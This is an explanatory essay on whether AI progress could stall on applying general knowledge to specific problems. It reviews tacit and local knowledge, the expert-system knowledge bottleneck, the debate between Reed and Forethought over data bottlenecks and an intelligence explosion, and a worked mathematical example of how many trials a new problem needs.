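# Could AI progress stall on applying general knowledge to specific problems?

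## What the bottleneck hypothesis claims

The bottleneck hypothesis is that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will keep acquiring general knowledge without much trouble, but progress will be limited by the slower work of applying it, because each specific problem depends on details that general knowledge leaves out. This matters for forecasts because many people expect that once AI systems can do AI research, systems that are good at everything will follow shortly after. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) calls this inference almost the default story of AI progress and disputes it.

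Someone who has never built anything can design a staircase on paper, because school geometry gives the height and depth of each step and the angle at which to cut the boards. But when they build it, the floor turns out to slope, one board has bowed, and the screws split the wood near its edge, so the stairs wobble even though the geometry was correct. Salvatier (2017), in *Reality has a surprising amount of detail*, treats such problems as general. He spent much of his youth building sheds and floors for his father, and the experience taught him the lesson in the essay's title. In a passage reproduced in Vox Occident's *reality is complicated* (2017), he adds that people run into the same kind of problem when they first grow vegetables or use an unfamiliar software package.

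Venkatesh Rao asked the opposite question in *Does Reality Have a Surprising Lack of Detail?*, on his newsletter Contraptions, after seeing 280 characters of code draw a turbulent ocean against a rocky coast. His answer was "No, but it's kinda complicated." Drawing the coast differs from carpentry because the code can draw any convincing coast, while a carpenter's work has to fit one particular house.

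### Two senses of "high-dimensional"

Both knowledge and problems can be high-dimensional, meaning they involve many variables, so the phrase "high-dimensional knowledge" can mislead. A metallurgy textbook relates hardness, temperature, cooling speed and carbon content for a whole family of steels. This is abstract knowledge, which covers many cases, like a physical law, a textbook method or a general strategy. It may involve many variables and still contain nothing specific to a particular batch of steel. A single problem is high-dimensional when it has many details of its own, and it is hardest when the effect of each detail depends on the others.

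Bicycles are a small example. R&D World reports that researchers studying why some bicycles stay upright by themselves could make many unstable designs stable by adjusting any one of three design variables. So whether a given value of one variable works depends on the other two. The researchers also suspected that generations of bicycle builders had left useful regions of the design space unexplored, even though this example involves only three variables.

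The bottleneck hypothesis concerns applying abstract knowledge to a problem of this kind. A system may know how the variables relate in general and still have to find out which combination works for the specific problem. It is natural to ask how long that takes in each problem domain, a bounded area of work with its own materials, tools, goals and tests of success. Examples include drug development and machining, where engineers have run practical tests of AI models.

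### Tacit knowledge, local knowledge and transfer

General knowledge leaves so much out partly because some knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it in practice but have not written it down, and often cannot. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell," and gave swimming and riding a bicycle as examples. Hugh Hunt, an engineer at Cambridge, notes that when cyclists are asked how they stay upright, they mostly credit the gyroscopic effect of the spinning wheels, which is far too weak to do the job at a leisurely speed. They ride well anyway, but a machine that learned cycling from their explanations would learn the false theory. Polanyi applied the point to science as well as bodily skill. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) argues that no rules account for how a scientist finds a good idea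 for starting an inquiry.

Polanyi's argument concerns the limits of what instruction can convey, and it leaves open what can be learned through practice or observation. A machine may be able to learn a skill from examples even if people cannot put that skill into words, as today's image recognition systems did.

Local knowledge, by contrast, consists of facts about one particular place, machine, organisation or case, whether or not anyone has written them down. The classic account is the economist Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argued against central planning. Hayek distinguished scientific knowledge of general rules from "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples are a shipper who earns a living by filling the half-empty holds of tramp steamers, an estate agent who knows this week's opportunities, and a manager who knows which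 machine is idle. He pointed out that people in any occupation have much to learn after their theoretical training ends. He also thought that statistics could not convey such knowledge to a planning board, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences.

None of that is hard to put into words. Anyone standing next to an idle machine can report that it is idle. But only the person on the spot knows this, and the information may soon be out of date. Giving the system access to the files, the sensors and the telephone is therefore an obvious remedy for a shortage of local knowledge, but not for a shortage of tacit knowledge. Hayek also showed that a person with a good summary may need little other information from elsewhere. When tin becomes scarce, the rise in its price is enough to make users economise,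 even if they never learn the cause.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) use this opening to argue the opposing case in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. In their model, a café's oven earns nothing without the manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood. While the manager cannot pass that knowledge on, the business does better if the manager owns the café. Once AI turns the knowledge into records that headquarters can copy, the manager's advantage disappears. They think AI is already doing this by digitising archives, extracting skilled workers' habits from recordings of their work, and finding patterns no human would list. Their example is Walmart, where software can be used to infer a customer's tastes from detailed till data better than a shopkeeper would.

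This reply to the bottleneck hypothesis has a weakness, because Brynjolfsson and Hitzig define the AI they model as able to do all the cognitive work that humans do, which assumes most of what is in dispute. Their examples are stronger evidence, though in most of them someone had first installed a till or camera, or made a transcript. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* objects that such arguments treat different kinds of knowledge as alike and whatever is left over as an engineering detail.

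The AI company Thinking Machines agrees with Hayek. Its *The Future Worth Building Is Human* says intelligence alone is enough in fields like chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and can be stated, and no relevant information is hidden. Elsewhere, such as in kitchens and shops, the know-how is scattered among the people doing the work, and it keeps changing. Thinking Machines sells models that customers can adapt to their own knowledge, so this is also a sales argument. Still, whether a field has a fixed, stateable goal and no hidden information is a good rough guide to whether to expect a bottleneck there.

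If neither tacit nor local knowledge comes ready-made, a system has to acquire it domain by domain, and its progress depends on transfer, which means using something learned in one setting to do better in another. Far transfer is transfer between settings that look very different. In *Training AI will take longer than you think* (2025), published in his newsletter Wyclif's Dust, David Hugh-Jones asks whether the tacit skills of a good lawyer would help an AI become a good doctor, and whether a town planner's skills in Leeds would carry over to Bristol. He expects little carry-over because people spend years specialising. The analogy with people may fail in either direction, since a model is trained on far more text than any person has read but has far less direct experience.

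### How a language model acquires what it knows

A language model starts as a network of adjustable numbers that produces nonsense. In pretraining, the developer runs it through an enormous amount of text and has it predict each next word or word fragment. After each batch of predictions, the learning algorithm, which is the procedure that turns experience into skill, adjusts the numbers to make the right words more probable. This procedure produces the trained model, but improving one does not automatically improve the other.

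Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. A task with such an automatic score is called a reinforcement-learning environment; a typical example is writing code that has to pass a set of tests. In Hugh-Jones's example, a model in pretraining is rewarded for completing "2 + 2 =" with "4" because many people have written that, whereas in reinforcement learning it is rewarded because 4 is correct. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model answers that nobody has ever put on the internet, but someone must build the task and the scorer, and such tasks are much scarcer than text.

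Much of the later argument depends on two properties of this process, data coverage and sample efficiency. Data coverage is whether the training data contains any examples of a skill, regardless of their number or quality. A trillion more words of law and literature wouldn't teach a model how a certain pump sounds before it fails. Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* lists examples of how good people can be at this, such as learning to drive in a few dozen hours and learning a new job, but notes that the term probably covers a mix of separate abilities. Each property can compensate for a lack of the other. A model that learned a workplace as fast as a good apprentice could do without prior coverage of it, while a model that learns slowly needs nearly everything in its training data beforehand.

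### An earlier bottleneck

AI researchers met a similar problem when they began building expert systems, programs that reasoned from a stock of specialist knowledge, in the 1960s. Getting the knowledge into the programs was the slow part. Later writers often credit the idea of a knowledge-acquisition bottleneck to the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, as *Learning Linear Causal Models* does with a 1977 reference. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe's 1984 book on the medical program MYCIN, traces the observation to 1970 and to DENDRAL, a program for chemistry. DENDRAL's builders had written the atomic weight of carbon into a function, and had to rewrite the function whenever a new element or isotope came up. They moved such facts into tables, which made adding a fact trivial, but finding out what the experts knew was still hard.

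MYCIN, which advised on infectious diseases, stored its knowledge as rules. One rule was that if a culture came from the blood, the organism is an anaerobic gram-negative rod and it probably entered through the gut, then it is a bacteroides with certainty 0.9. To add a rule, an expert told a programmer what to change. The programmer made the change and re-ran old cases, they discussed whatever had broken, and the expert tried new cases until something else went wrong. *Knowledge Engineering* calls the time this cycle took one of the key problems in building an expert system. The builders had also assumed that rules were independent enough for an expert to write one without looking at the rest. Some experts could not, mainly because they could set a new rule's certainty only by comparing it with neighbouring rules. Experts also sometimes had to consider how the program would combine the rules,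 so the problem of interacting details recurred inside the knowledge base.

In *Tiger in a Cage*, Feigenbaum (1993) described the finished systems' performance as often world-class in narrow areas. But the systems did not spread through business computing. Tom Gruber, who did his doctoral research on the problem, gives the bottleneck as the main reason in *Knowledge Acquisition*. Companies chose plain databases, which were far easier to build and maintain.

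Learning from data then removed the need to write rules by hand. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton generalised from several such episodes that methods that use more computation have beaten methods that build in human expertise. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* reviews the cases, including AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing itself and overtook programs full of expert strategy. A sceptic about the present hypothesis can fairly point to this history, in which researchers declared a bottleneck and a general method bypassed it.

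It is less clear how far this gets around the bottleneck. The MYCIN chapter already mentions learning from hospital and repair records as a way to skip much of the interviewing, provided the terms in the records are good enough for solving the problem. That condition still applies. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, asks whose knowledge these systems use. For language models, much of it comes from the people who wrote the training text. AlphaZero needed no such people because the rules of chess are enough to score any game exactly. Most work has no rules that can score it this way, and much of it produces no text to learn from.

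### Delay, rate and stall

The hypothesis has three versions, from weakest to strongest. In the delay version, the difficulty of applying general knowledge delays progress only once. Systems struggle when they first enter practical work, but they learn how to learn on the job and then take up new domains quickly. In the rate version, the delay recurs in every domain and permanently slows progress. Hugh-Jones holds this view. He thinks neural networks are capable of anything humans can do, but expects a slow process in which "different domains of expertise are conquered one by one". In the stall version, progress halts in many domains because the experience needed costs too much, takes too long to arrive, or goes out of date before a system can learn from it. Thinking Machines comes close to this view for models that a laboratory trains once and then freezes, but not for models that keep learning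 alongside the people who use them.

The versions of the hypothesis differ in what they assume about practice time. Suppose there are *N* domains, each needs a time *T* of practice, and developers can work on *k* of them at once. The total time is then *N* × *T* / *k*. To use invented figures, 1,000 domains at three months each would take 25 years if developers worked on ten at a time, and two and a half years if they worked on a hundred. In the delay version, *T* shrinks as the system gains experience of other domains. In the rate version, *T* stays roughly the same, and the severity of the slowdown depends on how many environments, workshops and laboratories developers can run in parallel, which sets *k*. In the stall version, the required practice is unattainable for a large share of the domains.

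Other limits on AI could produce the same slow curve. Developers might run short of computing power, energy or text, and Econlib mentions both energy and data as constraints on scaling. Customers might also hold back. Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, expects large, inefficient and government-supported sectors to adopt AI late, and Brookings' *Why gen AI can't fully replace us for now* lists legal responsibility and charges for data as obstacles separate from tacit knowledge. The bottleneck hypothesis concerns failures that would remain without these limits, as when a well-read model with ample computing power and a willing customer fails at a real job because it lacks details it could have learned only by doing that job. A hospital's refusal to buy a system that works would not be evidence for the hypothesis.

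If the delay version is right, models should need less practice in each new domain than in the last, and the gap between their scores on knowledge tests and their results on the job should narrow with each generation. If the rate version is right, skill in a domain should depend closely on practice in it. Training in one domain should do little for its neighbours, and the practice needed per domain should hold steady even as general knowledge grows. If the stall version is right, results in many domains should level off well short of competent human work, and neither more practice nor a better general model should improve them much. If the hypothesis is false, models that know more should do better at unfamiliar jobs on the first attempt, roughly in line with how much they know.

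Uneven performance, which people often cite in this debate, is weaker evidence than it seems. Econlib describes a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which a system's knowledge consists of scattered points with gaps between them. Scaling up shrinks the average gap, but the gaps stay unequal, and a user's random question is more likely to land in a wide gap than a narrow one. Users therefore keep meeting surprising failures even while the system improves steadily. Tyler Cowen, in *Austrian economics and AI scaling* (2024), on the blog Marginal Revolution, doubts that one can place such systems on a single scale at all, since knowledge in Hayek's tradition is lumpy and full of "walls".

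A single test on one date has the same weakness, because the delay, rate and stall versions all predict that a model will fail at the job today. They can be told apart only by repeated measurements, both of later models on the same job and of the same model after practice.

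## The argument from missing practice, and the replies to it

Reed doubts that automated AI research would soon lead to systems that are good at everything, because people become good at most kinds of work by doing them. Artificial researchers in a data centre could not practise running election campaigns, winning customers or trying out physical prototypes. They could keep raising their scores on tests, though. Reed uses the term "Goodhart singularity" for a data centre whose scores climb towards superintelligence while its skill outside the laboratory does not keep up. The term refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. He thinks companies can get the missing practice only by putting AI to work throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

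The most detailed reply is *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought. Forethought expects AI to match people at AI research first, which would set off a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Afterwards, AI would learn the thousands of other jobs in the economy. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to do most of the work within a year of the explosion.

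### Practice, and records of practice

Reed's main evidence that skill needs practice is how uneven AI systems are. He says few people in 2016 would have predicted a system that beats Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but comes nowhere near practising law. He also mentions Mechanize, which supplies reinforcement-learning environments, and where an engineer spends a week building one environment to fix one failure in a leading model. This would be an odd way to work if skills carried over easily from task to task.

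The unevenness alone does not prove much, since Gans's model of scattered knowledge also produces it without assuming anything about practice. A reader replying to Reed on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that generalisation can arrive suddenly. In grokking, a network that has memorised its training examples abruptly starts to get new cases right after further training. Reed admits that he may be wrong about how well reinforcement learning generalises, but he says AI companies have had more than a year to show that it generalises well and have not. Forethought also calls generalisation from reinforcement learning fairly limited so far. Both sides therefore expect a trained model to do badly at things it has not practised.

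Reed argues that the internet lacks examples of practice for most tasks, even though people have written about nearly everything. He says they have left descriptions, commentary and advice, but no record of the steps someone took. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. He also suggests asking a language model for strategy in Dominion, a card game with a lot of advice online. He says the model writes well about the game, but its training rewarded it for advice that looks good and never for winning.

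Code is the main exception, because a program is itself text. To show how much this matters, Reed asks how far AI coding would have got without the internet, given today's talent and computing power. He guesses that progress would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most other kinds of work are in that position now.

Ramani and Wang, a journalist and an AI researcher, made a similar point in *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, published in The Gradient in 2023. In their jobs, they kept running into questions that no book or website answered well, even though some expert had a solid answer but had never written it down. An AI company can pay for answers like that. Ramani and Wang thought that where the knowledge is tacit, as a master chef's may be, AI might have to learn by doing, in the real world. They found it hard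 to imagine AI learning this way where mistakes have serious consequences, as in running a multinational firm or teaching a child to swim.

They also worried about data, citing a warning that high-quality text might run out by 2026. Forethought thinks a shortage of good text held AI back in 2025, compared with a world that had more of it, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. So AI companies found a way around a real shortage of data, but they did it by giving models more practice, which is what Reed says models will need for everything else.

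Forethought separates three problems that people tend to lump together as a shortage of data: quantity, quality and coverage. More Wikipedia articles, or more coding exercises of the same difficulty, add quantity. Replacing mediocre solutions with expert ones improves quality. One of Forethought's examples of poor coverage is very close to Reed's complaint: training data may include finished financial models in Excel but no record of anyone building one. Because Reed's argument is about coverage, neither more text of the existing kind nor better text would answer it. Companies can buy some of the missing data, and OpenAI has reportedly paid more than a hundred former investment bankers to build financial models for training.

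Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, partly agree with Reed. In April 2025 Erdil told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the real world contains so much detail that reasoning about it is no substitute for observation. "You need to see it," he said. But he did not think this would keep AI from transforming the economy, because companies can scale up experiments and data collection too, and more economic activity leads to more discoveries. He expected them to gather data for new skills largely by deploying AI widely, as they already do when a chatbot shows two answers and asks the user to pick one. He expected a system that could do literally every remote job only around 2045. But he and Besiroglu still expected AI to bring explosive economic growth, so a person can accept everything Reed says about detail without expecting progress to stall.

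### Trained models and learning algorithms

Reed expects critics to answer that AI will come to need far less data. He replies that even an enormous improvement in sample efficiency won't help if there is no relevant data.

Forethought does not really dispute Reed's zero, which on its plan describes the situation before anyone has started collecting experience. A company would first use the software explosion to find a learning algorithm that needs no more experience than a person does. It would collect the experience afterwards, when each job requires only a little.

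The company would have to find that algorithm mainly on digital tasks, and sceptics object that what AI learns on digital tasks transfers poorly to real ones. Forethought thinks the sceptics are confusing the trained model with the procedure that trained it. AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both chess and Go, even though a network that has learned chess cannot play Go. Researchers developed the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, for text, then found it also worked for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for hunting on the savanna, and people have since used it for string theory.

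This distinction is sound, and it refutes the common argument that because today's models fail at something, any learning algorithm they might invent would fail too. But the examples are weaker evidence that AI would learn real jobs *quickly*. Chess and Go both have exact rules that let a program practise against itself, so the move from one to the other is little evidence about a job without such rules. The Transformer worked on very different kinds of material, but developers had to supply large amounts of data each time.

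Self-driving cars show that a method can carry over to a new setting and still be slow there. The news site Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* summarises findings on the case by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Developers of the cars used an approach similar to AlphaZero's self-play. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours, but the cars have taken decades, because safety and other practical concerns limit how fast each round of learning can go. Forethought's side would answer that a teenager learns to drive without crashing thousands of cars, so a learner as efficient as a teenager would need far fewer rounds.

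That makes human learning the most important of the examples, since people do pick up new jobs from little experience, but they have a lot of help. Erdil told Patel that language, culture and imitation give people much more efficient training data than animals get. He doubted that a person without any relevant knowledge would do much better in a strange environment than a lion sent to hunt lizards in the Sahara. A physicist who retrains as a doctor goes to medical school, where teachers have chosen the cases and arranged the practice. A new AI system might benefit from the same teaching where it exists.

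Forethought describes how a company could look for a learning algorithm that carries over to real work. The company would develop a method on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics, and then test it on very different ones, such as the video game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and government computer systems. It would also try the method on a few real jobs, and repeat the process until a method worked on all of them. Human learning did not evolve to be useful for accounting, whereas a company could aim for this kind of usefulness and measure its progress.

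Reed also appeals to evolution, and draws the opposite lesson. He considers whether automated researchers might perfect continual learning, meaning learning on the job after training has ended. But he thinks they could not tell which of two such algorithms was better without a diverse set of real problems to test them on, which evolution had. Forethought's procedure partly addresses this objection, because testing a method on a few real jobs takes much less data than training a model on all of them. It does not help much if the jobs that matter most give slow or ambiguous results, because the tests will too.

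Neither side can point to a strong record of past improvement. Reed says the efficiency gains so far seem to come mostly from better data rather than better algorithms, and Forethought finds it quite plausible that better data explains a large part of them. Forethought is therefore unsure whether training from scratch will ever become as efficient as human learning. It is more hopeful about in-context learning, where a model learns from the material it is given without any change to its adjustable numbers. Models already learn much more efficiently this way, but they cannot keep it up over long periods. Forethought thinks a solution would probably need "neuralese", a form of memory in which a model stores its internal states instead of words. Other possibilities are having AI generate training data from a small amount of real data, and a massive search for entirely new methods. Forethought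 expects some combination of these approaches to succeed, and its argument depends on that expectation.

### Simulated practice

Companies might also try to create the missing practice. This already works in mathematics, as Transformer explains. An AI system can write many problems and keep the ones that pass a check, which then become training data for the next model. It helps that checking an answer is easier than finding one.

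Reed doubts that this will work for most jobs, partly because checking becomes much harder. He cites SWE-Bench, a test in which models repair real software. The people who maintain that software would reject almost half of the repairs that AI graders accept, and software is among the easiest kinds of practical work to grade. Making the next model better at politics inside a data centre would mean relying on a much worse grader, without elections to show when the grader was wrong.

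Reed's other reason, which he says is more speculative, is that some facts do not exist until people deal with one another. Nobody can look up what customers will pay for a product that no one has offered them, and the customers may not know either, so even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator would lack the answer. He calls this a Hayekian point and illustrates it with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes around twelve hours. He spends weeks preparing a strategy for each game, and his opponents make it useless by about the fifth minute.

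This is a good example, but part of it counts against Reed. The winner of those games did not know in advance what everyone else would do either, and may have won by adjusting better during play, where a fast learner would have the advantage. Human entrepreneurs also open for business without knowing what their customers want. So Reed gives a good reason to think that AI would need experience with real people before it could do such work well, but no reason to think that it would need more experience than a person does.

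Forethought expects AI to build practice tasks out of real information from the internet, paid experts and companies that already use AI, rather than invent an accurate market inside a data centre. The tasks would mainly serve to develop the learning algorithm, so they could be wrong about how restaurants work and still be good practice at learning an unfamiliar business. According to Transformer, sceptics think this is circular, because models do not understand messy workplaces well enough to simulate them and will not until they have data from those workplaces. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to train an AI restaurant manager entirely by simulation, but less so for a company that also plans to collect data from real restaurants.

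Reed allows for something like this in a footnote. He says an AI company could build its own factories and hire workers to wear cameras and motion sensors on the job, and he thinks this may well happen. In his view, the speed of AI progress would still depend on the company's involvement in the real economy, partly because of the expense. But this is very nearly Forethought's plan, and the remaining question is how long the recording would take.

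### A thousand people for four months

Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing video cameras on their heads. In four months they would produce 4,000 months of experience, or about 333 years (Forethought gives 300). If a newcomer needs a year to learn the job, that is over 300 times as much experience as the newcomer gets. Companies could also record every job at once. In the formula *N* × *T* / *k*, *k* would then equal *N*, so the total time would be *T* however many jobs there are. Recording 1,000 different jobs would take a million people, a small share of a large country's workforce.

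But 300 years of recordings would be enough only if AI learned much more efficiently than it does today. Forethought says that language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many word fragments as a person ever processes. A system with some 300 times a newcomer's experience could learn 300 times less efficiently and still match the newcomer. On those figures, the learning algorithm would first have to become roughly 300 to 3,000 times more efficient. This comparison is crude and probably too harsh, because a model that has already read most of what people have written may need much less data to learn one more job.

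Rare events are a further difficulty. An event that happens to a worker once in ten years on average would appear in the recordings about 33 times, which may be enough. If it happens once in 1,000 years of work, there is a 72 per cent chance that it would not appear. Most human workers never see such an event either, and they prepare for it with drills, manuals and other people's stories, some of which a model could use too. But a model that does the work of a million people would face it about 1,000 times a year, and every copy would have the same gap in its experience.

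Recording more people does not help when an event happens only at certain times. A thousand Kansas wheat farmers who wore cameras from January to April would record more than 300 years of farming but no harvest. Similarly, a thousand bankers who recorded the same four months might capture no financial crisis.

The recordings would also end before many results were known. A camera can show a manager choosing a strategy in March, but not whether the strategy worked three years later. This may not matter for an AI system that only has to match a competent manager, because it can imitate what good managers do. To do better, it needs to know which of their choices turned out well. Transformer mentions an extreme case: an AI system might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. Both sides mostly accept that such delays can happen.

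Reed also has doubts about the method. He asked Transformer to suppose that every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, narrated their work and answered the AI system's questions. He suspects that researchers would need months of this data to begin, that their first attempt would fail, and that they would then need more time to work out how to use this new kind of data. He thinks these delays could add several years to the process. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several leading AI companies, thinks that raw recordings of experts are probably too unstructured for current methods to use directly. Both objections are about today's methods, and Forethought assumes better ones. But Reed's guess that the first attempt would fail is reasonable for almost any project of this size, and Forethought's four months cover only the recording.

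Some skills are specific to one role in one organisation, so there are not 1,000 people to record. Forethought expects AI to learn these skills by shadowing the one person who does the job, as an apprentice would, and accepts that this would be slower. It might not be very slow, since Erdil told Patel that even in a particularly difficult job a new worker may start to be productive after six months. Reed, who credits the point to Herbie Bradley, says the tasks themselves may also change once companies start using AI, which would make recordings of the old work out of date.

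Forethought is more uncertain about whether firms would share their data at all. Unlike a customer who refuses to buy a finished system, a firm that keeps its data to itself withholds the practice that AI would learn from. Many firms depend on knowing things their competitors don't, and companies that sell AI to businesses currently win customers by promising never to train on their data. Forethought's first answer is that an AI company could pay a firm more for its data than the firm ever expected to earn, because the data would be worth more to the whole economy than to one firm.

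Forethought also shows how this could go wrong. In its example, the sandwich industry consists of three companies that make bread, butter and cheese, and each earns $1 a year. If all three sold their data to an AI company, the industry's profits would rise from $3 to $9 a year. If only two sold, profits would be $5, but the third company would control a scarce ingredient and take $4 of that, leaving the two sellers with $1 between them instead of $2. So no two companies want to sell without the third. And if all three are about to sell for $3 each, any one of them can do better by holding out for $4. The deal might therefore collapse even though it could triple each company's earnings. Forethought isn't sure how realistic this is.

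Forethought has more confidence in exclusive deals, in which an AI company trains a system on one firm's data and lets only that firm use it, so the firm keeps its advantage. But the AI company then can't pool recordings across firms, which was the reason for having 1,000 people. If they worked for 20 firms of equal size, each system would learn from 50 people and have about 17 years of experience instead of 333. That could be enough for a system that learns as well as a person, but it leaves much less margin for one that learns less well. Forethought also recognises that employees may resist being replaced and that the law may delay some uses of customer data. It relies on competition to overcome these obstacles, so its one-year guess applies only to competitive industries.

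### What Forethought concedes

Forethought's largest concession is that, at the start of the process, companies have plenty of code to train on but few examples of research taste, a researcher's sense of which experiments are worth running. If reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly, companies may need to record their researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of AI research before they can automate it. They do at least have direct access to the work they need to capture, since they do AI research themselves.

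Another problem would arise once AI began to invent new techniques. Today's models learned the Transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials, questions and programs that used the idea in different ways, not just from the paper that introduced it. A new technique would have no such literature, so a model might match human researchers on existing methods but fall behind them on its own inventions. Forethought calls this the paradigm tax. AI could write the missing tutorials, but it would need many varied ones, and models often learn less from AI-written text. The problem would disappear once AI could learn a new idea from a few examples, as people do.

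Data quality would cause a similar slowdown. Companies now improve their data largely by drawing on what experts know and what people have built. Once AI matches the best human work, those sources would run out, and AI would have to construct better examples itself, for instance by thinking about each one for much longer.

Forethought thinks these delays would lengthen the explosion but not stop it from speeding up. Suppose it would otherwise take four months to get from human-level AI to somewhat better AI, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With the delays, those stages might take six months and six weeks. Both stages would be about 50% longer, but the second would still be much shorter than the first. Forethought would be surprised if missing data more than doubled the total time.

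This conclusion depends on the handicap staying the same from one stage to the next. Forethought argues that it would, because no stage above human level can draw on human examples. But Reed's worry about graders applies here too. If work becomes harder to check as it gets further beyond what people have done, the handicap would grow, and progress might not speed up.

The explosion could also fail for reasons unrelated to data. Forethought says a shortage of computing power could very plausibly block it, because some software improvements help only in larger training runs. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, for the research group Epoch AI, warn that the debate relies on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise. If there is no explosion, Forethought's reply to Reed lacks its usual explanation of where the efficient learning algorithm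 would come from, though someone might still find one more slowly.

### Which has to come first

A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether the explosion could begin before AI learns about as efficiently as people. The reader argued that research taste has to keep up with a moving field, and that a researcher must already learn efficiently to acquire it from a few new results. Forethought replied that people would keep doing the parts of the research for which there is little data. It added that without people, AI could get by through constant checking and testing, and make up for its inefficient learning with speed and numbers. Reed, who is less hopeful, told Transformer that a very good automated researcher would probably be worse at finding new paradigms, and efficient learning may require one.

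Reed and Forethought agree that most jobs are missing from the training data and that AI will need some real experience of them. They disagree about whether a company can find a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's, and confirm that it works, before it has much of that experience. If it can, the company can gather the rest quickly, many jobs at a time. Otherwise, it will have to deploy AI widely to discover how to make AI learn better, and progress towards general skill can't go faster than that deployment.

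## What mathematics says about the number of trials a new problem needs

For simple problems, one can count exactly how many trials a learner needs, and the counts vary a great deal.

Suppose a factory bakes a protective coating onto metal parts. The production line has 20 settings, such as oven temperature, baking time and belt speed, and each can be low, medium or high. That makes 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. At one trial a day, testing them all would take more than nine million years.

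An engineer who knows the relevant physics and chemistry can fix 15 of the settings in advance. That leaves five settings, with 3⁵ = 243 combinations. General knowledge has cut the options by a factor of about 14 million, but the factory still can't coat anything until the engineer finds values that work for the other five. The number of trials this takes depends on whether the five settings interact and on what the engineer learns from each trial.

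### Interaction and feedback

Suppose first that the settings do not interact, so the best temperature is the same whatever the baking time, and that each trial gives a reliable score for the coating's quality. The engineer runs one trial with everything at medium, then tries the other two levels of each setting in turn, which takes 1 + 5 × 2 = 11 trials in total. The engineer then combines the best level of each setting, even if nobody has tried that combination.

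This shortcut can fail if settings interact. A hot oven may give the best coating when the baking time is short. But if the engineer raises only the temperature, the coating burns, and if they shorten only the time, it stays soft. Each change alone makes the coating worse, so the engineer leaves both settings at medium. If the engineer knows that two of the settings interact only with each other, and the other three only among themselves, they can test every combination within each group, which takes 1 + 8 + 26 = 35 trials.

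In the worst case, only one of the 243 combinations works, and a trial shows only whether the coating passed or failed, so a near miss looks the same as a hopeless attempt. The engineer has to try the combinations one by one, and will need 122 trials on average to find the right one.

Better feedback would greatly reduce the number of trials. A technician looking for a break in a long wire can test the midpoint, discard the good half and repeat. If a test could halve the coating options in the same way, eight tests would be enough. In information theory, each such answer provides one bit. The first pass-or-fail trial in the worst case provides only about 0.04 bits, because the engineer was already almost certain it would fail.

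| | All 20 settings unknown | Five settings unknown |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction, with a quality score | 41 trials | 11 trials |
| One working combination, pass or fail only | 1.7 billion trials on average | 122 trials on average |
| Each test halves the options | 32 tests | 8 tests |

Five unknown settings can take eight tests or 122, depending on how they interact, so the number of variables alone is a poor guide to how hard a problem is. The table also shows that general knowledge saves the most trials when the settings interact most strongly. It saves 30 trials if the settings are independent, but more than a billion if only one combination works.

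It has to be correct, though. If the engineer got just one of the 15 fixed settings wrong, all 243 trials would fail in the case where only one combination works. The engineer would then have 30 possible corrections to consider, each with 243 combinations. Even if they knew there was exactly one mistake, they would need about 3,900 trials on average, including the first 243.

Intelligence can't get around the minimum of eight either, because seven yes-or-no answers can come out in only 128 ways, too few to tell 243 options apart. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by an anonymous computer scientist, gives a simpler example of the same limit. If someone has three siblings and reveals the sex of two, no superintelligence can work out the sex of the third from that alone. The essay also argues that learning takes some minimum number of steps, and that a system can skip steps only by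 reusing knowledge from somewhere else. The engineer does this by fixing 15 settings before the first trial. The essay gives no way to calculate the minimum for something like discovering gravity, and its suggestion that the number is large is a guess.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, bears on whether a cleverer search method could beat the average of 122. If every possible way of assigning results to a finite set of options is equally likely, any two search methods that never repeat a trial perform equally well on average, because the result of one trial carries no information about any other. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) gives an informal version: a method that beats blind random search on one set of problems must do worse than random search, on average, on the rest.

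In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition under which all methods tie. The problems in the class must be equally likely, and the class must be "closed under permutation", which means that shuffling which result belongs to which combination in any problem in the class gives a problem that is also in the class.

The one-combination coating problem meets this condition if each of the 243 combinations is equally likely to be the right one, because shuffling only moves the right answer to another combination. So every method that doesn't repeat a combination needs 122 trials on average. Without further information, a superintelligent engineer would need as many as someone working down a list. Having more than one acceptable answer lowers the average. If *m* of the combinations work, it is 244 / (*m* + 1), which is 61 trials for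 three working combinations and about 24 for nine.

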